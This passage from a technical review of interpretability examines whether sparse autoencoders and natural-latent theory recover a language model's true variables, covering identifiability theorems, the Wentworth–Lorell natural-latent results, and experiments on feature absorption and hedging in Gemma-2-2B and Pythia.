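| $X_1$ | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| the pair $(X_1, X_2)$ | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

No choice makes all three values zero. This is usual, because an exact natural latent exists only when the parts obey an exact shared constraint and are otherwise independent. Even temperature doesn't meet that standard, since a chunk of gas gives only an estimate of it.

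The theorem therefore needs an approximate version, and Wentworth and Lorell prove one. Suppose Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{med}$ bits of dependence between the parts, and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent. Then Bob's latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

Their numerical example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely in advance. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

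The theorem's bound depends heavily on the size of the parts. Suppose a hidden fair bit is the only thing two parts have in common, and each part contains one copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. Each part then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees little because the hidden bit has only one bit of entropy. If each part instead contains 11 independent copies, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the bound drops below 0.01 bits. Similarly, a large enough piece of an animal is enough to tell whether it came from a dog or a cat, but a single atom is not.

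The average error can be small even when the error is large in the cases that matter to ELK. If Bob's variables left Alice completely unsure about the diamond in one case in 10,000 and certain in the rest, her average uncertainty would be 0.0001 bits.

### Testing SAE latents against the two conditions

The SAE loss measures how well a dictionary reconstructs one activation at a time from few latents. It does not test mediation or redundancy, which concern how separate parts of the world relate to each other. The dictionary that scores best on the loss can differ from the one that best meets these two conditions.

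In the earlier example of coloured shapes, three colours and three shapes form nine equally common combinations, and sparsity favours combined latents such as "blue square". Now let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two small patches from the interior of the same object. Each patch reveals the colour but not the shape, so a latent for "blue" is fully redundant across the patches. A latent for "blue square" has an entropy of 0.50 bits, of which 0.31 bits remain after observing one patch. Redundancy across patches therefore favours the separate colour latent, which the sparsity penalty would discard.

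This works only because the patches share colour and not shape. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were two photographs of the whole object, both would show colour and shape, and the conditions would not let us distinguish one variable with nine values from a pair of variables with three values each. Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, so any description that contains the same information is equally good. Wentworth describes a partial remedy, which is to look for components of a summary that are natural over different chunks of a system. In an electronic circuit, this can separate the summary into individual wires and transistors.

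To test SAE latents in a language model, an analyst could take two passages from each of many documents. The model would have to process each passage separately so that information from the first doesn't enter its activations on the second. To test redundancy, the analyst would check how well a latent's activity on one passage predicts its activity on the other. To test mediation, the analyst would train one predictor of the second passage on the proposed latents alone, and another on the latents and the first passage. If the second predictor did better, that would suggest the passages depend on each other in ways the latents don't explain.

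A latent for Arabic script would do well on redundancy, since almost any sentence of an Arabic article shows the script. It would fail mediation on its own, because two halves of an article also share a subject, an author and a list of names, so mediation should be tested on a set of latents. Adding latents to the set improves mediation but worsens redundancy, because the set also captures more details that appear in only one half.

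A rare latent, such as one that fires on 0.01% of passages, has an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits, so it would satisfy redundancy to within 0.0015 bits even if its activity were pure noise. A fair test would have to compare the remaining uncertainty to the latent's total entropy. No one seems to have published such a test on SAE latents.

Even a good result would leave the choice of observables to the analyst. In a forum discussion of the theory, Adragna considers a collection of N dogs. All of them share whatever makes them dogs, but each subset, such as the grey dogs with three legs, shares further properties and so has its own natural latent. A collection of 20 dogs has about a million subsets. This division into narrower latents looks very much like feature splitting. Each narrower latent might be natural over some set of observables, so the conditions don't determine how large a dictionary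 should be unless there is an independent reason to prefer certain observables.

### From the theorem to a neural network

Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply the theory to a real network. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three to four months on an image editor meant to work by changing natural latents inside a standard image generator. They hoped these variables would match human concepts better than those in earlier editors, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step to see whether the theory would work without much refinement. It did not work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it.

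The failure is weak evidence against the theory, since a hurried implementation can fail for many reasons. An earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits had gone about equally well, but it was judged by a lower standard, which was to produce any natural change in the image. Still, the theory has yet to be used to recover human concepts from a large network, whereas SAEs have at least produced latents that people can label.

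They chose images because pixels are closer to the physical world than text is. Words are already the product of human concepts, so a pattern in a language model might reflect how people write about dogs but little about dogs themselves. But an image is a flat projection of a scene from one angle and in one light, so it isn't obviously a cleaner starting point.

By 2025 the pair were mainly trying to find the next piece of the theory. Wentworth describes two routes. The territory-first route is to look for properties of physical systems that make certain abstractions uniquely suited to them. For example, chaos in a gas makes its energy such an abstraction. The mind-first route is to train networks on data from real physical systems, look for convergence in what they represent, and try to infer from this which abstractions are natural. This second route requires a way to recognise how a network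 stores the structure of its environment without knowing that structure in advance.

SAEs are based on the guess that networks store structure as sparse combinations of directions. Wentworth doubts that this guess is complete, but natural latents don't supply a better one. According to Wentworth, the theory explains much about which information has to be passed around and much less about how to represent it. It also leaves open what laws relate the high-level variables to one another, and an ontology includes those relations as well as the variables.

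Training introduces a further gap, because a network may not learn a latent even if it is natural. A commenter on Wentworth's update argues that networks learn by small local steps, so they may never find a solution whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. The usual example is subset parity, the task of determining whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are long random strings of bits whose hidden selections always have the same parity. That parity is an exact natural latent, because each string determines it and the strings share nothing else. But a network trained in the ordinary way would probably never learn it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a network would treat the strings as unrelated and so would not agree with Alice about the observables.

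### Objections from physics and from human values

The gas is the best case for the claim that abstractions belong to the world, and some of the objections concern the gas itself. To define its entropy, physicists count the microscopic states that look the same from outside. Since positions and velocities vary continuously, they first have to divide the possibilities into cells, and classical physics doesn't determine their size. They also have to decide which states count as looking the same. If the textbook example depends on choices like these, a different observer might choose differently and end up with different macroscopic variables.

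The objection is weak for cell size, because halving the cells' size doubles every count, which adds the same constant to every entropy and leaves the temperature unchanged. The choice of which states to group together matters more. The argument from chaos gives a reason to group them by energy, but only for an observer interested in the gas after it has settled and at a scale much larger than its molecules.

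Another objection is that temperature has no single physical basis. A gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature, though they consist of different things. The definition of a natural latent allows this, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be different functions. If the two gases are in thermal contact, an observer can calculate their common temperature from either gas, using a different method for each.

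The dependence on scale is harder to answer. Light behaves like rays at large scales and like waves at small ones, but the ray description predicts infinite brightness where rays focus, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Explaining the fine pattern that actually appears there requires wave theory. A system that had learned about light in terms of rays would need new concepts to describe this pattern, not just more precise versions of its old ones. Two observers working at different scales might therefore share no set of observables to which the theorem could apply.

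Today's models do share a scale with us, because people took the photographs and wrote the text they train on. Cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people point them at things they find interesting. This could be enough to explain any overlap between the models' concepts and ours. Different models could also have similar concepts because they train on similar data, and most comparisons between models can't rule this out. The source of the overlap hardly matters to an analyst who wants to read a present-day language model, but it matters a great deal to anyone who expects the overlap to survive a change in training data.

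Concepts that involve human values raise a separate difficulty. Another commenter on Wentworth's update argues that "love" and "humour" may be natural for humans but much less so for an AI, because they depend on how a particular kind of mind works. "Contamination" is a simpler case. A pinch of soil contaminates a soup and a pinch of salt doesn't, partly because of what the cook wants.

One reply is to separate human values from the things people value. Trees, diamonds and other people could be natural abstractions even if the full pattern of what people want from them is not. This is enough for narrow ELK, which involves only plain factual questions. A second reply is that a model trained on human writing has to represent human reactions to predict that writing. This is probably true of current language models, but the reply again relies on the training data, not on nature.

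It also brings back the problem of the human simulator. A guard's belief that the diamond is safe affects both his logbook and his telephone calls. Each reveals the belief, and the belief may explain most of what they have in common, so it can be just as natural over those observables as the diamond's location is over others. The belief and the location would both pass a test for natural latents, and the analyst would still have to tell them apart.

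### Five requirements

Neither proposal requires features to be atomic. In other respects the two make similar demands on a recovered feature:

1. It must be reproducible. Someone who trains another SAE on the same activations, with a different random seed or a somewhat different dictionary size, should recover the same variable, or at least the same information in a form that is easy to match. If not, the variable may come from the analyst's settings.

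2. The set of features must be complete for its purpose. For ELK, it must include everything the model knows that bears on the question. For natural abstraction, it must account for all the dependence between the chosen parts of the world.

3. The model must use it. A function of the activations can correlate perfectly with a fact, or satisfy both conditions for a natural latent, even if the model never computes anything from it. The model's predictions have to depend on the variable in the way they would if it represented that fact.

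4. It must be translatable into human concepts by a rule that people can find and apply. The theorem of Wentworth and Lorell shows when such a rule exists but not how complicated it is.

5. Its label must be correct where humans cannot check it. A feature for human belief, mislabelled "diamond present", could meet the other four requirements and still give the wrong answer when it was needed.

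## Mathematical results on when a sparse dictionary is unique

Of the five requirements, reproducibility has the most mathematical results, and many of them predate language models. A dictionary that reflects the model's own ontology should at least be the only one that fits the model's activations under the chosen rules. Whether only one fits depends on how sparse the data are, how the dictionary's directions lie relative to each other, and which combinations of features occur.

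### Rotation in factor analysis

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study intelligence tests, explains many observed scores by a few hidden variables called factors. Suppose pupils' scores in reading and arithmetic are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One psychologist explains them by a verbal ability v, which equals the reading score, and a numerical ability n, which equals the arithmetic score. Another prefers a general ability g and a leaning towards words t:

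$$g = \frac{v+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad t = \frac{v-n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The second psychologist recovers the reading score as (g + t)/√2 and the arithmetic score as (g − t)/√2. Both accounts reproduce every score exactly, and g and t are uncorrelated, just as v and n are. In general, if a matrix W turns a list of factors f into scores, then for any rotation R

$$W\mathbf{f} = (WR^{\top})(R\,\mathbf{f})$$

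The analyst can therefore rotate the factors and undo the rotation in the matrix without changing the fit, so no amount of test data can show which pair of abilities the pupils have.

Naming the factors doesn't help identify them. Brian Everitt's *Cambridge Dictionary of Statistics* (2002) describes reification as naming such factors and then treating them as if they were directly measurable. An analyst who labels an SAE latent "diamond present" risks the same mistake.

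In 1935 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with "simple structure", in which each test depends on only a few factors. SAE training similarly favors representing each input's activation with only a few latents, although a latent's direction may involve every coordinate.

### How sparsity can break the tie

Suppose two features lie along perpendicular axes and every data point contains only one of them. A dictionary aligned with the axes needs one latent per point, while a rotated pair needs two for at least some points. If only one latent can be active per point, the dictionary must use the original directions, though their order and scale can vary.

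Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove a general version. They assume that each data vector is $\mathbf{y} = A\mathbf{a}$, where the matrix A has m columns and the list $\mathbf{a}$ has at most k nonzero entries. They also assume that two different sparse lists never give the same data vector:

$$A\mathbf{a}_1 = A\mathbf{a}_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{a}_1 = \mathbf{a}_2 \quad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } \mathbf{a}_1, \mathbf{a}_2$$

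This is the spark condition. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) writes the condition as k < spark/2. Suppose the data include k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k columns. Then, with probability one, any other matrix with m columns that reproduces the data exactly, using at most k nonzero coefficients per sample, has the same columns as A up to order and scale.

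The proof is easiest to follow for k = 1, where the data lie on m different lines. An alternative dictionary must have a column on each line, and it has only m columns, so they must match the originals. For k = 2, samples built from columns 1 and 2 fill one plane, and samples built from columns 1 and 3 fill another. The alternative dictionary must reproduce both planes, which meet only along column 1.

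These assumptions are hard to meet for a language model. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, and it compares only dictionaries with the same m and k, which an SAE's analyst has to choose. It also requires samples of every combination of active latents. With 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ combinations, so no dataset could contain them all. This sampling condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller set might be enough.

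Noise can also make two different codes hard to tell apart if they give nearly the same activation. This can happen even when the directions satisfy the spark condition exactly, as randomly chosen directions almost always do. A standard safeguard is low coherence, where coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between two directions. If k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the sparse code is unique. But for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, μ can't be below about 0.033, so this guarantee covers at most 15 active latents. Weaker conditions allow more, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high coherence as likely unavoidable in the activations of large language models.

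*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) allows dictionary size and sparsity to vary. It assumes that activations are sums of at most K out of M fixed directions, and that these directions satisfy a stronger form of the spark condition. It also assumes that every set of K directions occurs, with strengths varied enough that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains the data. Under these assumptions, no well-behaved dictionary of any size can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K latents per input. An exact dictionary with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K latents on some input.

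Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word meaning "no sidewalk". They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature approximately recovers the most common ones if its sparsity is suitable and each feature sometimes occurs without the others. They acknowledge that someone could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features.

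### When sparsity favours the wrong dictionary

In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, representing an object takes one active latent if the dictionary has the nine combined latents, but two if it has the six separate ones. A limit on the number of active latents therefore favours the combined latents.

The L1 penalty favours them too, just as it favoured the merged latent in the vault example. Suppose blue and square have perpendicular directions $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, both of length 1. The combined latent's direction, $\mathbf{d} = (\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$, also has length 1, and the activation for a blue square is

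$$\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

so the cost falls from 2 to √2, about 1.41, with exactly the same reconstruction. For p perpendicular features that always occur together, the cost falls from p to √p. Merging never raises the cost, because the length of a sum of vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. The same saving helps to produce feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing because a more specific one has taken over its direction.

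This can happen without enlarging the dictionary. For example, two features of one kind and two of another form four combinations, the same as the number of individual features. For this case, the forum post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* derives the same drop in activity by a factor of √2 when the latents line up with the combinations.

The penalty can also favor the correct dictionary over a rotated one, depending on how often the features occur together. Suppose the data has two perpendicular features with strength 1, and the dictionary has two latents whose values may be negative. A fraction q of the inputs contain both features and the rest contain one. The penalty averages 1 + q for latents aligned with the features and is √2 on every input for latents along the two diagonals. It is therefore lower for the aligned latents if q is below √2 − 1, or about 41%,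 and lower for the diagonal ones if q is above it.

Whether an SAE learns separate latents for two features also depends on whether their strengths vary separately. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* considers two frequent features that tend to occur together. If they occur in roughly fixed proportions, one merged latent can represent both. If their proportions vary widely, a merged latent leaves an error that the SAE can reduce by using separate latents.

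A tight limit on L0 can override that reason. If an SAE can use only one latent for $\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}$, a latent for blue alone leaves a squared error of 1, while the merged latent leaves no error. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that, at low L0, an SAE with the correct latents can reconstruct worse than one whose latents mix correlated features, and argues that most SAEs in use have an L0 that is too low.

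The wrong dictionary can even be the unique one. Let the brightness of the coloured shapes vary, so that the colour and shape features always rise and fall together. All the data then lie on nine lines, and by the theorem for k = 1, the nine combined latents are the only dictionary of nine entries that uses one latent per input. The six separate latents, by contrast, are not unique among dictionaries of six entries with two active. We can add any vector $\mathbf{v}$ to every colour direction and subtract it from every shape direction, since

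$$(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{v}) + (\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{s}$$

If colour and shape instead vary in strength independently, blue squares fill one plane, blue circles fill another, and the two planes meet only along the blue direction. The six directions are then unique up to order and scale.

### Making sparse autoencoders identifiable

The classical theorems concern the best possible dictionary, but an analyst has the one that training happened to produce. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability in terms of training. An SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data from the same source give almost the same dictionary and almost the same latent values, up to the order and sign of the latents. In symbols, with dictionaries D and D′, encoders f and f′, and a matrix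 Π that only reorders latents and flips signs,

$$\|D - D'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \epsilon_D, \qquad \|f(\mathbf{x}) - \Pi f'(\mathbf{x})\| \le \epsilon_z$$

for almost every activation $\mathbf{x}$. The definition includes the latent values because a stable dictionary is not enough. Take the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and allow two to be active. The first two, each with value 1.4, add up to (1.4, 1.4), and so do the last two, each with value 1. Two SAEs could share this dictionary, reconstruct equally well and activate entirely different latents. An L1 penalty would prefer the second pair, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty. Nelson and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem from a construction of this kind.

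They list three properties of ordinary SAEs, a "dark triad", that get in the way of identifiability, and propose a change for each:

1. Latent values can't be negative, so dictionaries often contain two nearly opposite directions where one would do. The remedy is to keep the k values that are largest in absolute size, whether positive or negative.
2. Nothing ensures that the directions are different enough for a sparse code to be unique. The remedy is a penalty on the latents likely to be active together, which pushes their directions towards right angles. For two directions, the penalty equals the square of their cosine.
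3. The encoder is nearly linear, while finding the best sparse code is a hard nonlinear problem. The remedy is an encoder that refines its answer in five steps.

The first remedy, using signed latents, would merge pairs of features into single variables in the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, because opposite directions in those networks represented different features.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that SAEs are nearly identifiable under certain assumptions. Reconstruction error must be small on almost all inputs, and the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, must have nearly perpendicular directions. Latents must occur in varied combinations, and within each combination their values must vary enough. When they later checked the proof with Lean, a language for formal proofs, they found that their original version of the last assumption was too weak, so they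 replaced it and repaired the proof.

To test the changes, they trained SAEs several times with different seeds. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. One dataset was synthetic, built from 4,096 known random directions in 768 dimensions. Another contained activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the table, similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched directions in two runs. Overlap is the number of matched latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

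| Activations | Changes to the SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | none (TopK) | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | all three | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | none (TopK) | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | signed values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | signed values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | all three | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

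On the synthetic data, the remedies work almost perfectly. On the language model, allowing signed values raises the number of latents that two runs share from roughly 23 of 40 to 31. The multistep encoder then gives the best reconstruction but the least stable latents. The researchers attribute this instability mainly to optimisation, with training settling in different places in different runs. It may also be that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 directions, whereas the synthetic ones were constructed that way. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

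Either way, the results count against using reconstruction error to judge whether an SAE has found the right variables. They also suggest that stability matters little for some uses, because all the versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a benchmark of how well the latents detect known concepts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a more drastic remedy, fine-tuning the language model together with the SAE while keeping the decoder directions perpendicular. This makes features easier to recover reliably, but it also changes the model. The resulting features describe the fine-tuned model well but may not describe the variables the original used.

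### The geometry each encoder assumes

An SAE can be perfectly reproducible and still miss a concept on every run. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the region of activation space in which each latent is active. For a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest.

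Suppose a model represents three concepts along one direction, at lengths 1, 2 and 3. Before the ReLU, a latent's value changes linearly along that direction, so its value at 2 is the average of its values at 1 and 3. A latent that is active at 2 must therefore also be active at 1 or 3, so no single latent can be active only for the middle concept, whatever the training data or seed.

TopK is more flexible because latents compete for the k places, so one latent can replace another as the activation changes. According to Hindupur and colleagues, it can separate concepts that differ in angle. But it uses the same number of latents on every input, which implicitly assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Earlier research suggests that the number varies. Truth may take a single direction, for example, while the days of the week form a circle in a plane.

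Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data and real activations, and found that SAEs missed concepts that broke their assumptions. They also built SpaDE, an SAE that allows for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it found concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that no single architecture suits every model. This makes choosing an SAE circular, because the right one depends on how the model arranges its concepts, and the analyst trains the SAE to find out what those concepts are.

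### The case that sparse coding recovers the right variables

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They suppose that hidden variables z, such as whether a picture contains an elephant, produce the data through a nonlinear function g. A network then turns the data into activations through another nonlinear function f. The combined map from z to the activations may still be linear.

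They support this with a 2024 theorem by Reizinger and colleagues, which applies to networks trained to classify data using a final linear layer. If the data come from a particular kind of clustered process and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the combined map is linear, meaning the network has undone g up to a linear transformation.

In a small demonstration, Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activation for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

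A linear transformation can still mix the variables, and sparse coding is supposed to undo the mixing. If at most K of N variables are active at once and the activation has M dimensions, the variables can be recovered with high probability when M is greater than a constant times K log(N/K). For a million variables with 100 active, K log(N/K) is about 920. Many language models have several thousand dimensions, so they could plausibly meet this condition, depending on the constant.

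The two halves of the argument rest on assumptions that don't yet match. The linearity theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables, whereas superposition involves more variables than dimensions. The theorem also places the variables on a sphere, where typically all of them are nonzero, while sparse coding needs most of them to be zero. Ordinary text may not come from the clustered process that the theorem describes, even though predicting the next token resembles sorting text into categories. The recovery bound assumes a known linear map and a good way to find sparse codes. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that an SAE's simple encoder falls short of optimal recovery, and they suggest this may explain why SAE latents differ between runs.

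Klindt and colleagues also mention the binding problem. If a model only added up colours and shapes, a blue triangle with a red square would give the same activation as a blue square with a red triangle. A model that can tell these scenes apart must store something about the combinations. A "blue square" latent might then be a variable of the model after all, and a sparse dictionary with only colours and shapes would be incomplete.

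### Which assumptions an analyst can check

| Assumption | What an analyst can check in a language model |
|---|---|
| The SAE reconstructs activations almost exactly | Easy to measure, and current SAEs leave a clear error |
| Latents active together have nearly perpendicular directions | Measurable on a sample of inputs, but not for every possible combination |
| Features occur in varied combinations and strengths | Measurable for the latents, but not for the model's own features |
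| L0 and dictionary size are right | *Sparse but Wrong* proposes a way to estimate L0 from the decoder; there is no comparable direct check for size |
| Concepts have the geometry that the encoder assumes | Testable for concepts that the analyst can already label |
| Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | Only indirectly, for example by testing predictions about larger dictionaries |
| Training found the best possible solution | No practical check, though disagreement between runs shows that something has failed |

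The problem in the third row is the hardest to overcome. An analyst who has only the nine combined latents will find that each occurs alone and at many strengths, and that any two occur on different inputs. The combined latents therefore pass the test for variety, even though the underlying colours and shapes would fail it.

### A unique dictionary may not be the model's

Suppose a later layer of the model uses the blue direction to predict the word "blue", regardless of shape, and another layer uses the square direction to count corners. The model then has separate variables for colour and shape. If the strengths of the colour and shape directions always vary together, every run of a nine-latent SAE could still return the same nine combinations, with perfect reconstruction. This dictionary would be unique for its settings but would not contain the model's variables.

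Uniqueness can also fail even when the model has a definite variable. If the model stores the day of the week as a position on a circle, the variable occupies a plane. Any two perpendicular axes describe that plane equally well, so separate SAEs might learn different ones. Nelson and colleagues call run-to-run stability a prerequisite for recovering the truth. This is correct if the truth is a list of single directions, but for the circle, the runs only need to find the same plane.

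Nelson and colleagues do not claim that an identifiable SAE recovers the process that generated the data, or that it stays identifiable on data unlike its training set. The second limit matters for the vault because the training set may lack examples of a theft that no one can detect.

The same problem arises in psychology, where a single factor can fit a set of questionnaire answers well even if it has no effects of its own and all the effects come from the separate things behind the answers. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) argues that researchers should test the causal claim instead of inferring it from the fit. A "blue square" latent allows a similar test. If the model uses it as one variable, later layers should respond to the combination as a whole. If a layer responded to blue in the same way for squares, circles and triangles, that would be evidence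 that the model keeps colour separate from shape, no matter how many SAEs learned the combined latent.

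## Experiments where the true features are known

Researchers can test whether a dictionary is correct, and not merely stable, by building synthetic activations from features they chose in advance. They can then compare each SAE latent's direction with those features and count the inputs on which the latent fires when it shouldn't or fails to fire when it should. They can't make these comparisons on a language model's activations because nobody has a list of the model's features.

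### From toy models to recovery tests

Elhage and colleagues chose the input features of their toy networks, mainly to study how a network packs features together rather than how to recover them.

In a recovery test, the experimenter chooses a direction for each feature, adds up the directions of the features present in each example, and trains an SAE on these sums instead of a network's activations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) begins with a very easy case, four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1 and independently of one another. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features.

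This success depended on several favourable conditions. The features occurred independently, the dictionary had exactly as many latents as features, the sparsity setting suited the data, and every feature was a single direction. Relaxing these conditions one at a time shows how much each one mattered.

### Feature absorption

Features in a real model are unlikely to be independent, because many concepts imply others. Every elephant is an animal, so a model with a feature for each would never activate "elephant" without "animal". When an input mentions an elephant, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the animal direction to the elephant latent and activating the animal latent only for other animals.

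| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents in the correct dictionary | Active latents after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 5% | "animal" and "elephant" | "elephant", which now adds both directions |
| Other animal | 20% | "animal" | "animal" |
| No animal | 75% | none | none |
| Average L0 | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. Chanin and colleagues call the change feature absorption. Someone who looked at examples that activate the animal latent would see dogs, horses and whales, and would probably label the latent "animal" without noticing that it never fires on elephants.

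Absorption can also happen gradually. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ be perpendicular directions for "animal" and "elephant", and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The animal latent's encoder direction is $\mathbf{a} - \delta\mathbf{e}$, and the elephant latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{e} + \delta\mathbf{a}$. On an elephant, the animal latent takes the value 1 − δ and the elephant latent takes the value 1, so the SAE's output is

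$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{a} + (\mathbf{e} + \delta\mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{a} + \mathbf{e}$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the average latent activity, 0.05(2 − δ) + 0.20, falls as δ rises. Each small step from the correct solution towards absorption therefore lowers the loss.

This proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions. Under the penalty that Templeton and colleagues used, which includes that length, a fully absorbed elephant has a penalty of √2 instead of 1. Absorption then lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27, a smaller reduction than in the proof.

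In the toy experiment, the team changed one of the 5% features so that it occurred only when the 25% feature did. The SAE then showed absorption, as the proof predicts, while the latents for the two independent features stayed correct. Absorption also occurred under less idealized conditions. When the parent feature (the "animal" of the pair) varied in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 on an example where both features had strength 1, and not at all where the parent's strength was 0.75. When the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on examples with both. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, also absorbed features, because a latent saved on one feature can be used to reconstruct another.

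In the vault, a latent labelled "tampering" might not activate for one common method, such as hanging a photograph in front of the camera, because a latent for photographs had absorbed the tampering direction. Retraining the SAE might not reveal the gap, because the dictionary with this absorption has the lower loss and every run could converge on it.

### A spelling test in real language models

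Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying a concept whose correct answer is always known, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for it with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For every letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects that letter from the model's activations, and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

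In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every S-word and nothing else. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 typically does. It therefore contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

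Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent. When the team removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared.

In the second test, the effect on the model's answer ran through the direction that the probe had learned from S-words in general. This is evidence against the possibility that the model might have memorised the spelling of "short" separately, without using any general variable for S-words, in which case it would not be an error that latent 6510 didn't fire. The model therefore seems to use one variable that the SAE had divided between two latents.

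The team also built an automatic measure. It counts a case as absorption only if none of the main latents for a letter fire, the probe is correct, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect on the answer. This strict definition misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent fires weakly. Even so, the team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

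Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, and each can take over part of a general one. This casts some doubt on the "true features" conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that larger dictionaries come closer to the ideal set of features.

### Too few latents

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but introduces a different error. Take the same animals and an SAE with only one latent. If the latent points exactly along $\mathbf{a}$, it reconstructs other animals perfectly and misses the elephant part of each elephant, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it tilts towards $\mathbf{e}$ by an angle θ, the average error becomes

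$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

The minimum is about 0.038, at a tilt of roughly 13°. The best single latent is therefore an animal latent with an elephant component about 0.24 times as large as its animal component. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-latent SAE on features with exactly these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter. They call this mixing feature hedging.

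Any correlation between a feature that has a latent and one that lacks a latent can cause hedging, even if neither feature implies the other. If the correlation is weak and positive, a strong sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing, because the mixed latent would fire more often. If the correlation is negative, the latent picks up a negative component of the missing feature, and the penalty doesn't prevent it.

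Hedging is harder to measure in a language model, where the true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues took a trained SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones now represented, the old latents' decoder directions should have moved along the new latents' directions by more than chance. On Gemma-2-2B, they moved furthest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. The movement shrank as dictionaries grew, but it was still above chance at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

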